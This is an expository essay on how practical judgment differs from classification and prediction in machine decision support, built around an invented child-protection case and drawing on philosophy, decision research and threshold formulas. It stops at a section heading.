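# Judgment and pattern recognition in machine decision support

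## What judgment means and how it differs from classification

A decision support system gives a score, a recommendation or an explanation to a person who formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may deteriorate, courts to estimate who will miss a hearing, and child protection agencies to rank reports of abuse. For most of their history, these systems returned a number or a category. With language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, the number may now come with advice and several paragraphs of reasons.

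Practical judgment, or judgment for short, means deciding what to do in a particular case by recognizing and weighing what matters in it, and taking responsibility for the decision. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts it with "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. Machines that both reckon and write well raise the questions of what judgment requires beyond classification and explanation, and whether anyone is responsible for the result when the system cannot be.

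### One family and four steps

In an invented case, a school nurse calls a county child protection office about a six-year-old boy who has come to class hungry and without a coat on several winter mornings. He lives with his mother and a baby sister. The caseworker who takes the call enters the family's names, and her screen shows a risk score of 17 on a scale from 1 to 20. Below the score, she sees a recommendation to open an investigation, followed by three well-written paragraphs about two earlier reports, the mother's treatment for opioid dependence and an eviction last year. The caseworker has until evening to decide what the office will do.

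Most of this is already in use. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked with a score from 1 to 20 since 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). In May, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2026) announced $6 million for child welfare agencies to pilot predictive models. Indiana is one of ten recipients (Indiana Department of Child Services, *DCS to receive grant from ACF*, 2026). CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, describes a writing tool for social work that records conversations and generates case notes and assessments with action points.

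Four steps lie between the nurse's call and the end of the matter, and the screen makes it easy to run them together.

Classification means assigning a case to a category, or giving it a score, from patterns learned on earlier cases. The software did this when it gave the family a score of 17. Prediction goes further by making a claim about the future, for instance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years in 30 of every 100 such families. Deciding means choosing whether the office will close the file, telephone the mother, visit, help with the rent, or investigate. The last step is answering for the decision, which means the caseworker gives her reasons when the mother or a supervisor asks for them, and changes course if those reasons turn out to be bad.

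Predicting an outcome is different from deciding what to do about it. A chance of 30 in 100 is compatible with every option on the caseworker's list. It is also a forecast of what happens to such families under the office's usual practice, rather than an estimate of how a visit would affect this one. A family at high risk may gain nothing from an investigation, while one at moderate risk may need only a winter coat and a month's rent.

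Forecasting researchers use "judgment" more narrowly, to mean an expert's own prediction. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) starts from the finding that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. That finding is strong evidence about prediction, but it does not settle who should choose between a visit and an investigation, or on what grounds.

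### Where the number and the text come from

A risk score begins with a table of old cases. Each row shows what the office had on record about a family on the day of a report, and what happened later. To fit the score, developers adjust a formula until its estimates for these families match the outcomes as closely as possible. The office then runs a new family's record through the same formula. In Allegheny, the first table held nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 features such as earlier referrals. The current outcome is court-ordered removal from the home within two years.

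People choose that column, and they can choose badly. The county's first version also predicted re-referral, meaning whether someone would report a family again within two years after the office had turned away the first report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that this outcome had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, and the county dropped it. Until then, the screen showed the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. In the county's own illustration, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. Anyone who read that 15 as a measure of danger was misreading a forecast of another report. Removal is a closer stand-in for harm, but it still records a court's decision rather than the harm itself.

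A language model, by contrast, is a large network of numerical weights that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across enormous collections of writing, then train further on examples and ratings of good answers. In the caseworker's office, software passes the model the referral, the score and an instruction to recommend an action and explain it. The model generates its reply fragment by fragment, drawing each one from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before the answer. The recommendation and the reasons therefore come from one continuous process, and nothing in that process checks the written reasons against whatever determined the recommendation. A good written explanation is evidence that the model has learned what a sound justification looks like, but researchers have to test whether the stated reasons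 also led to the recommendation.

### Going wrong with an accurate score

The caseworker can decide badly even if the family's record contains no errors and its score of 17 is accurate, meaning that about 30 of every 100 families with that score lose a child to court-ordered removal within two years.

She can miss what matters. Near the end of the call, the nurse mentioned that the boy asks to stay late at school on Fridays, when an uncle visits, but the form has no field for that. *Salience* is the part of judgment concerned with which features of a case count as reasons, including features that no input field records. The 17 is still true of families with this record, but the Friday visits may set this family apart from the others.

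Fluent text can hide an important detail. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria, examines a case in which a worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report was about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. OVIC found that the generated text contained inaccurate information that downplayed the risks to the child. Futurism quotes OVIC's account of the worst passage. Child protection had received a report that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the draft presented the doll as a strength of the parents, who were providing "age-appropriate toys". The sentence would be unobjectionable as a general remark about dolls and child development. The worker submitted the report, so they missed the problem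 too. This single case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often.

Caseworkers also notice things that the record leaves out. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Staff disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. The transcripts show the reasons staff gave, but not whether the staff or the scores were right.

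The caseworker might notice everything and still respond too strongly or too weakly. *Proportion* is the fit between the strength of a response and the weight of the reasons for it. Taking both children into care tonight because of a 30 per cent chance of removal over two years would be out of proportion, and so would posting a leaflet after hearing about the uncle. British judges already treat proportion as a separate question from the facts. The Upper Tribunal's *COB v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2026) did not involve a machine, but concerned the body that can bar people from working with children. The judicial summary deals with mistake of fact under one provision and with proportionality, as a possible mistake of law, under another.

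Some decisions also involve a *tradeoff*, a choice in which getting more of one good means getting less of another. An investigation may uncover neglect early, but it may also frighten the mother away from her drug treatment, and it takes hours that another family needs. Allegheny County says its tool is meant to reduce both missed dangers and intrusive investigations of low-risk families, and a more accurate score can do both up to a point. Once the score is as accurate as it will get, investigating more families means fewer missed dangers but more needless intrusion. When an office picks a decision threshold, the score at which it acts, it decides how many needless investigations to accept for each additional danger it catches, and a table of past cases doesn't contain the right number.

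Finally, suppose the caseworker chooses well and visits the next morning. The mother asks why, and the caseworker reads out the three paragraphs. The mother replies that the eviction did happen, but only after she stopped paying rent on a flat she had fled to escape a violent partner. If the caseworker cannot tell whether this changes anything, she has not answered the mother's question by reciting the explanation. *Answerability* means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons for a decision, and able to revise the decision in response. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word similarly, for the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and distinguishes it from being a fitting target of blame.

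The chance to reply matters in law in its own right. In *OJO v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2026), which also involved no machine, the Upper Tribunal judge held that the barring body erred in law by listing a person who had had no opportunity to make representations.

### Advice, automated decisions and who answers

In the example, a person decides throughout. In an automated decision, the system's output takes effect without anyone choosing it, as it would if the software itself opened an investigation into every family above a certain score. Many working arrangements fall between the two. In Allegheny, a family like the invented one would appear to the screener as the number 17, with no decision filled in. With a score of 18 and a child under 16 in the home, the screen would show "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and an investigation would already be selected. An intake supervisor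 could still reject it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Overrides were common in Allegheny, where staff followed 61 per cent of the automatic flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

According to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), machine learning research usually has a classifier predict a label, which an expert then uses to update a prediction. The paper describes systems that instead give the expert a short list of possible labels and require the expert to pick from it. Such studies measure how well a person and a machine predict together, but prediction is only part of the caseworker's job.

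The power to override a system does little good if the person who holds it has stopped checking the system's advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against available evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, a caseworker might forget the uncle because he does not appear on the screen. *Human oversight* means an arrangement in which a person can monitor, correct or stop a system's decisions. Under the federal grant terms in ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), agencies must provide a modest version of this by planning how they will set and evaluate risk thresholds, with opportunities for clinical overrides.

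*Accountability*, as distinct from answerability, means being open to sanction, or owing repair, for what a decision caused. Many writers combine the two. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes an agent as accountable to a forum that can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens for a similar definition. Separating the terms is useful in practice because either can apply without the other. The caseworker may explain herself fully and owe nothing because her decision was reasonable, while the county may compensate a family even though nobody there can reconstruct why it acted. Legal liability is a third concept, meaning a duty to pay, or exposure to a penalty, under the law of a particular place. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays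 for an employee's mistake.

Suppose an investigation goes badly for the family. The developers could not have foreseen the error, the county had bought the best tool available, and the caseworker had good reason to trust the advice she followed. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Whether such gaps exist is disputed. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that a gap would arise only if the machine had some kind of agency, and that otherwise responsibility lies where it does with any complex technology. In offices, responsibility may simply fall on whoever uses the tool. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which social workers assumed full responsibility for AI transcription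 tools but disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were and what "human in the loop" meant.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can establish what judgment is and whether something with nothing at stake could be answerable. To find out what a given program does with the detail about Fridays, someone has to run it on the nurse's report with and without that detail and see whether the recommendation changes. The result applies only to the versions and cases the researchers tried, and developers replace their models within months. If the recommendation changes, the program has responded to the detail, but whether responding is the same as judging is still open to argument.

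Formal models can calculate the threshold for a decision once someone has stated how bad each kind of error would be. Comparisons of experts with formulas show which predict better, but only for the outcomes that were recorded. Researchers can assign advice at random to test how it affects the people who receive it, though they have to do this in a setting where no real child is at risk. Case records and public inquiries cover decisions with real stakes. However, the cases are not a representative sample, because an inquiry usually begins after something has gone wrong, and nobody can rerun a case without the machine. Statutes and court judgments determine who must give reasons or pay in a particular jurisdiction, but a court can order a county to pay without deciding whether anyone there deserved blame.

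## Philosophical arguments that judgment is more than classification

Long before anyone built machines to imitate judgment, philosophers asked why people who know the right rules still decide badly. Critics of artificial intelligence later used their answers to criticize computer programs. Many of these arguments show that judgment is more than following rules. It is harder to show that it is more than classification, because a trained classifier relies on patterns in examples rather than written rules.

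### Rules and particular cases

In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, described practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) as a capacity to reason well about human goods and to act accordingly. His argument that it takes more than general knowledge has three premises:

1. Every action takes place in a particular case.
2. General knowledge guides action only when the person can tell what kind of case this is.
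3. People learn to tell this through perception and experience, and cannot derive it from general principles.
4. Practical wisdom therefore requires perception of particulars as well as general knowledge.

Aristotle uses diet as an example. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. For the same reason, the young can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. He writes that on subjects that take experience, they "merely use the proper language".

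This counts against the view that deciding is a matter of deduction. It does much less to separate judgment from classification, because knowing that chicken is a light meat is classification. Aristotle compares the relevant kind of perception to seeing that a figure is a triangle, which image recognition software can do. *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics* offers a broader account, in which perception can take in the ethical significance of a particular. On that reading, the caseworker in the invented case sees the uncle's Friday visits as a reason to worry, rather than just noticing that they happen.

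Whether software could do this too depends partly on what counts as experience. The model behind a risk score has had more exposure to cases and their outcomes than any caseworker, but it has never lived with the results of its own decisions.

A second argument in the same book does more to distinguish judgment from classification. Aristotle denies that a bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he wanted has deliberated well, because good deliberation needs a good end and what the man got is a great evil. A risk score, however, can be fitted just as easily to a badly chosen outcome, such as re-referral in Allegheny County. Language models complicate the point because they can write objections to a user's goal, but they learned to do so from human writing and human ratings, so people still supplied the ends.

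Immanuel Kant gave the problem of rules its sharpest form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes. His argument is a regress:

1. To apply a rule, a person has to tell whether the case falls under it.
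2. If this always took a further rule, the person would have to apply that rule as well, which would take another, and so on without end.
3. People do manage to apply rules.
4. At some point, then, they apply a rule without consulting another one, and this ability cannot consist in knowing more rules.

Suppose a county's manual tells staff to investigate when a child lacks adequate clothing, and a supervisor adds that in freezing weather "adequate" means a coat. Someone must still decide whether a padded school jumper is a coat, and whether it matters that a neighbour drives the boy to the gate. Each new clause settles some cases and raises questions about others. Kant observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. He thought examples sharpened the ability to apply rules well.

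If the regress is a problem for machines, it is equally a problem for people. People escape it by applying some rules without consulting others, and so do computers. A processor that compares a score with a threshold doesn't look up a rule for comparing numbers, because its circuits perform the comparison directly. In older rule-based software, a person did the hard part of the judging before the program ran, when they typed "no coat" into a form. In a trained network, that part takes place in numerical weights that the developers fitted to examples. Kant himself recommended learning from examples.

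Scholars also disagree about what the regress proves. Margolis (2013), in *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, points out that the regress never troubled Kant and holds that Ludwig Wittgenstein later dismantled it. *Regresses, Rules, and Representation* instead treats Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule as a forceful restatement of the regress. Katalin Makkai rejects the common reading that the regress must end in some immediate act that no rule governs, and takes it to show that judgment has to be exercised. On any of these readings, the regress shows that a set of rules cannot apply itself, but it does not settle what kinds of thing can apply the rules.

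### One feature as the reason

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell combined Aristotle's point about perception with Wittgenstein's about rules. The caseworker knows several facts, including the score, the eviction, the drug treatment and the boy's wish to stay late on Fridays. On McDowell's account, a good person would see one of them as *the* reason to act, and considerations that might otherwise have counted against it would lose their force. If someone could write this sensitivity down as a code, a person who lacked it could always act well by following the code mechanically. But McDowell concludes that no code can capture what the good person knows, because however carefully it is drafted, there will be a case in which following it mechanically is plainly wrong.

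The premise about unexpected cases rests on extensive experience, some of it from medicine, rather than on proof. The London Review of Books' *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* explains that rules for diagnosis have to use the same words as the patient's record, and that those words don't always stand for a well-defined concept.

The step from saying that no code captures judgment to saying that no machine can exercise it is much weaker. Wood and Rebera (2026) take that step in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they discuss military systems. They write that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss the features of the scene that raise doubts about attacking him. They hold that people can respond to such features through capacities that nobody can codify, and add that developers would probably have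 built these capacities into the machines already if anyone could.

That inference needs a further premise, that a machine can do only what somebody has codified. The opaque systems the paper discusses are a counterexample. Wood and Rebera define them as systems whose route from input to output neither users nor developers can see, and explain that these systems form their own models of patterns in data. The systems therefore use patterns that nobody codified. Wood and Rebera's practical advice, to train the character and judgment of the people who use opaque systems, does not depend on the claim that machines could never acquire the same sensitivity.

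In a 1981 paper, McDowell suggested that the things people call kind or cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could describe without sharing, at least in imagination, the concern behind the word. An outsider who had learned the word from examples would then misapply it to new cases. Language models offer a way to test this. If a model assumed to have no concerns applies "cruel" to new cases as competent speakers do, then either sharing the concern isn't necessary or the model has somehow acquired it from text. If the model makes odd mistakes on unusual cases, that supports McDowell's suggestion.

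### Relevance and the frame problem

The founders of AI research held that people could in principle codify every aspect of intelligence, as The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* recounts. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that to describe an action in formal logic, they had to state both what it changes and everything it leaves alone. For instance, they had to state that a person who looks up a telephone number still has a telephone afterwards. With 10 actions and 100 properties, a programmer may need close to 1,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*. Logicians later found compact ways to write "nothing else changes", which largely solved the technical version of the problem.

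Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which is how a system can tell what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while it is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still listing the irrelevant ones when it blows up.

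Hubert Dreyfus had made the general argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972):

1. Almost any fact can matter in some situation, so no fixed list of relevant features is enough.
2. A program that works from explicit facts and rules needs a rule to select the relevant facts. To apply that rule it must know what situation it is in, which it can represent only as more facts.
3. People avoid this circle because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and skills that make some things stand out.
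4. A program of this kind will therefore never match the human sense of what is relevant.

One of his examples was betting on horses. A bettor can study a horse's age, form and jockey, but on a particular day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to a plant near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

The argument has held up well as a criticism of the programs of its time, but not as a prediction about machines in general. Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes rule-based systems that might have proposed boiling a kidney to cure an infection, because boiling kills germs. If someone describes Dennett's room to a current language model, in new words and with a different object on the wagon, the model will usually mention the danger, although nobody programmed it with a rule about wagons. In a 1992 edition of his book,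 Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do without sharing human needs and bodies, but they now often generalize this way within the range of situations that people write about.

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a reason to interpret this success narrowly. She writes that language models "are handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of human text. People with bodies and needs had already picked out what was worth mentioning. She adds that AI still cannot deal reliably with anything outside its training. A weaker version of Dreyfus's claim therefore survives, in which what a machine treats as relevant depends on what people treat as relevant. In the caseworker's office, a model that receives a full transcript of the nurse's call may well pick out the Friday visits, but it cannot do so if the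 form has no field for them and nobody types them in. A generally competent model can also fail in a particular case, as when the draft court report in Victoria described a doll as a sign of good parenting.

### Fire commanders and recognition

The arguments so far assume that human judgment is something other than pattern recognition. The psychologist Gary Klein found evidence against that assumption in the 1980s. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fireground commanders about 156 decisions they had made at real fires. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare at least two options, but they found signs of this in fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions. In more than 80 per cent, the commander had recognized the situation as a familiar type and taken the action that went with it.

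Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. The commander sees a situation as typical, which brings expectations about what will happen next, goals that make sense, and a first course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, adjusts it if a problem appears, and moves to another option only if the first one fails. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant was spraying water on a kitchen fire that didn't behave like the kitchen fires he knew. It didn't die down, and the living room was too hot and strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed into a burning basement.

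The evidence consists of recollections, and people who act fast may not remember or even notice every option they weighed. Still, if the findings are roughly right, they raise a difficulty for McDowell. The lieutenant saw what mattered in a case that no manual described, as a good judge is supposed to, and he did it by matching the scene against earlier fires. Aristotle might have accepted this, since he also thought that practical perception came from experience of particulars. Anyone who wants to separate judgment from pattern recognition has to find the difference in something other than noticing what matters.

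Firefighting also makes little use of some parts of judgment. A commander rarely has to ask whether saving the crew is a worthwhile goal, and nobody in the building disputes that the fire should be put out. The caseworker has to weigh the boy's safety against the mother's recovery, and the mother may dispute both the facts and the goal. Klein's commanders did imagine the consequences of an action, which already goes beyond classification, but they did so to judge whether the action would work. Recognizing a situation can bring a familiar goal to mind, but when two such goals conflict, further pattern matching doesn't show which should take priority.

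### Calculation, care and stakes

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the subject as a moral question. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy on a large scale. Weizenbaum responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

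He granted for the sake of argument that computers could make psychiatric and judicial decisions, and that some of these might be correct. But he held that such decisions should come from someone who understands the person affected through having lived a human life. A computer decides on a different basis even when it reaches the right answer, so he concluded that people ought not to hand these decisions over, however capable computers become. Later benchmark results can't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on how well computers perform.

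Weizenbaum's argument can be challenged on moral grounds, though. A mother who keeps her children because a formula corrected a tired official's mistake may not mind that the formula lacks a parent's experience. Human judges also sometimes decide on grounds that no defendant should have to accept. Moreover, Weizenbaum was writing about handing decisions over to machines, while decision support leaves them to a person. His argument applies to the caseworker only if she has in practice stopped deciding.

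Smith, whose distinction between reckoning and judgment introduced this subject, offers a theory of what the computer's basis lacks. He belongs to a line of philosophers that includes Dreyfus and John Haugeland, and according to Krishnan (2020) he takes his main ideas about intelligence from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. His argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes down to this:

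1. To judge, one has to hold one's representations to account against the world itself, and to care when the two come apart.
2. In present computer systems, whether the representations are correct matters to the users and not to the system.
3. Present systems therefore reckon, however well, and do not judge.

His example for the second premise is a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. A trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the computer copies the file to the wrong stick. It cannot even grasp that there was a right one, because it has only the description "whatever is in the drive", as Lucy Keer (2022) explains in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*.

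Engineers could make the computer check a serial number, but a trickster could forge it. People are no better at detecting perfect substitutes. A mother won't notice if someone swaps her wedding ring for an exact copy. Smith's distinction between people and computers depends on the mother understanding that a swap could have happened, and on the fact that it would matter to her. A chatbot can now write a sensible paragraph about the possible swap, so the distinction depends mainly on whether the swap would matter to it. Mitchell quotes Smith's blunt claim that "Nothing matters to them" and thinks it remains true. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

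Keer finds it hard to tell when Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and when he is marking a place for a future theory, which is a serious problem for his argument. Smith also says that by judgment he means something like *phronesis*, involving wisdom, prudence and even virtue. He therefore uses one word both for taking an object as an object, which toddlers can do, and for wisdom, which many adults lack. An argument that machines can't take an object as an object would be much more damaging than an argument that they lack wisdom.

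### Whether the standard is too high

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, accepts that Smith may have described genuine intelligence well, but objects that he has described an ideal, which gives little guidance on when to use a machine. Smith admits that people often fall short of this ideal, so the case for keeping a person in the process cannot rest only on people being capable of judgment. A reckoning system may not need to care about children if it protects them reliably enough. An agency needs to know how often its staff exercise judgment, what happens when they don't, and whether a machine's failures would be worse.

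She also notes that Smith's standard presupposes a particular ethical outlook. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, can treat a decision as a problem of maximizing under constraints. That takes data and arithmetic, and a machine might do it better than a person. Thomas Hobbes defined reason itself as reckoning. The history of mental arithmetic is another reason for caution. People in the eighteenth century admired it as genius but lost interest once machines could do it, and definitions of intelligence have tended to shift to whatever machines cannot yet do.

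Smith fears that people will rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, but Pamuk points out that he doesn't say how to identify those situations. She finds a possible test in Mark Coeckelbergh's political conception of judgment, according to which political decisions need judgment and purely technical ones need only reckoning. The test is useful up to a point. Estimating a family's risk is technical, while choosing the threshold for an investigation is political, because the people who bear the errors never agreed to them. But Coeckelbergh regards almost every issue with AI as political, so the test may require judgment for nearly every decision, which wouldn't help an overworked office set priorities.

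Her criticism weakens Smith's argument as a guide to deployment much more than as an account of judgment, because a standard can be right even if people often fail to meet it. But an office that adopts the standard has to compare real caseworkers with real software, which requires empirical evidence rather than philosophical argument.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, raise a different objection. On their view, wanting to be warm is whatever state tends to be caused by cold and to make people shut windows. They can ask Smith what separates a system that cares from one that behaves in every circumstance as if it cared. If the two would act differently somewhere, perhaps under pressure or in a case nobody foresaw, researchers can look for that difference, and Smith's claim is about capability after all. If they would never act differently, Smith's distinction seems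 pointless, since it could never give anyone a reason to trust one system over the other.

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Most functionalists can agree, because they define a mental state by what it does, including what it does inside the system. But on their view, caring also depends on inner organization, which a machine might one day have.

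Some differences matter, however, even if they never show in conduct. A removal order signed by a skilled impostor may match a judge's word for word, but only the judge's is binding, because she has a standing that other people gave her and can take away. If Weizenbaum and Smith want, in part, a decider who has taken on the decision and stands to lose something by it, good performance alone won't provide one. This supports including such a person in the decision process, but it doesn't show that the person must notice or weigh the relevant considerations unaided.

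### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the most detailed recent case against machine judgment in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, combining claims about what models can do with claims about what they are. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a situation to forming a judgment that expresses one's values. They compare each stage with a stage of language model processing and argue that the two differ in kind every time. They conclude that models continue text plausibly without evaluating anything. The seven claims can be challenged in different ways.

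| Fault line | Claim about language models | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from text, without perception or a shared social situation | Partly overtaken: many models now take images and sound, which the paper calls derivative |
| Parsing | They cut text into fragments instead of interpreting a scene | Evidence that later processing does the interpreting |
| Experience | They have word statistics in place of memories and intuitive physics | Tests of physical reasoning, but no test would give them a lived past |
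| Motivation | They have no aims or feelings of their own | Better performance alone would not |
| Causality | They rely on surface correlations and build no causal models | Tests on unfamiliar causal problems, and study of the network's inner states |
| Metacognition | They cannot monitor their own uncertainty or withhold an answer | Tests of whether their confidence tracks their accuracy |
| Value | Nothing is at stake for them, and errors cost them nothing | Better performance alone would not |

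Language models have some ability to track their own reliability, whether or not this counts as metacognition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that their statements of doubt are only linguistic constructions. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. The larger models' estimates matched their success rates fairly well on many kinds of question, though less well on unfamiliar tasks. Models can also respond with "I don't know", even though they must always produce some text.

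The claim that text prediction can never yield a causal model has a similar problem. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its inner states encoded the position on the board. When they altered those states, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. A board game is far simpler than a family, but the result shows that training on sequences alone can produce something that works as a model of what the sequences are about. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which language models did much worse on hypothetical causal relationships. Those studies are evidence of a weakness in the models tested, but they don't establish that all text prediction has this limit.

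The paper's individual claims rest on a formal description of text generation as a random walk on a graph whose links carry the probabilities of each next fragment. From this, the paper infers that the model only moves from fragment to fragment and never arrives at a belief. The mathematics doesn't support that inference, because an observer could describe a human writer in the same way, by assigning a probability to each next word given all the previous ones. The description leaves out the process that produces the probabilities, and any belief would have to be in that process.

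Some of the comparisons also give people more evidence than the model. In one example, a model reads the transcript of a conversation and takes a threat for a neutral remark, while people in the room would catch the tone of voice. Someone who had only the transcript would miss the tone as well. Likewise, when an office feeds call transcripts to software, the caseworker who took the call has evidence the software never received.

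The claims about motivation and value, by contrast, never depended on what machines could do, and neither did Weizenbaum's objection, so a more accurate model would not affect them. The same holds for part of the paper's main concern, a condition called *Epistemia*, a term from an earlier experiment on how models rate news sources. In this condition, plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that the condition can persist even when every answer is correct.

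The claim that evaluation has disappeared is plausible for a caseworker who reads three good paragraphs and signs. It is less plausible for one who calls the school, hears about the uncle and crosses out the recommendation. Both caseworkers use the same model, so whether evaluation has disappeared depends on what people do with the text, not on the model's architecture alone.

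## Formal models of tradeoffs and proportion

A caseworker who evaluates a case herself, instead of signing what the model wrote, still has to choose an action based on a probability. Decision theorists have worked out exactly what this requires in the simplest case, with two possible actions and two ways the facts could turn out. More ambitious models deal with proportion and with goods that are hard to compare.

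### From a probability to an action

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to start treatment for a patient who has a 15 per cent chance (p = 0.15) of a serious infection. Let C_FP be the loss from treating a patient who doesn't need it (a false positive), and C_FN the loss from not treating a patient who does (a false negative), each compared with making the right decision for that patient.

1. If the doctor treats, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
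2. If she doesn't treat, she is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.
3. Treating is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP.
4. Rearranging this, she should treat when p is greater than C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing the infection is 10 times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The patient's probability of infection is 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the doctor treats. If a miss is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, so she doesn't treat the same patient. A more accurate test would not show which ratio is right.

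The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this calculation into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, with one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating. A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. A test that could move this patient's probability of disease from 0.15 to either 0.12 or 0.18 is useless to a doctor whose threshold is 0.09 or 0.20. It could help a doctor who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, because her threshold is about 0.17, which lies between the two possible results.

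Patients can supply the ratio themselves. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express it as the largest number of people worth treating to prevent one bad event. The lowest risk that justifies treatment is then 1 divided by the product of that number and the share of events that the treatment prevents. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, a patient who would accept treating 50 people to prevent one heart attack should take it if her risk is above 8 per cent. A patient who dislikes the side effects and would accept treating only 20 should wait until his risk passes 20 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, only the first patient should take the drug, even though the medical evidence is the same for both.

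The formula is easy to misuse when acting doesn't fully prevent the harm. C_FN is the loss that action would have averted, which may be much smaller than the whole harm. If treatment averts only half the damage from the infection, a ratio of 10 to 1 falls to 5 to 1, the threshold rises to 0.17, and the doctor should no longer treat at a probability of 0.15. The same correction applies in child protection, because a forecast that a child will be removed from home does not measure how much an investigation would help.

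The sum also rests on a moral assumption. When a patient takes a drug as a precaution, the same person bears the burden if it is needless and benefits if it is needed. In the caseworker's decision, the mother bears most of the harm of a needless investigation, while the boy bears the harm of a missed danger. Adding the two harms together assumes that a large enough gain to him can justify a loss to her, which many people accept only within limits.

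### Payoffs as judgment

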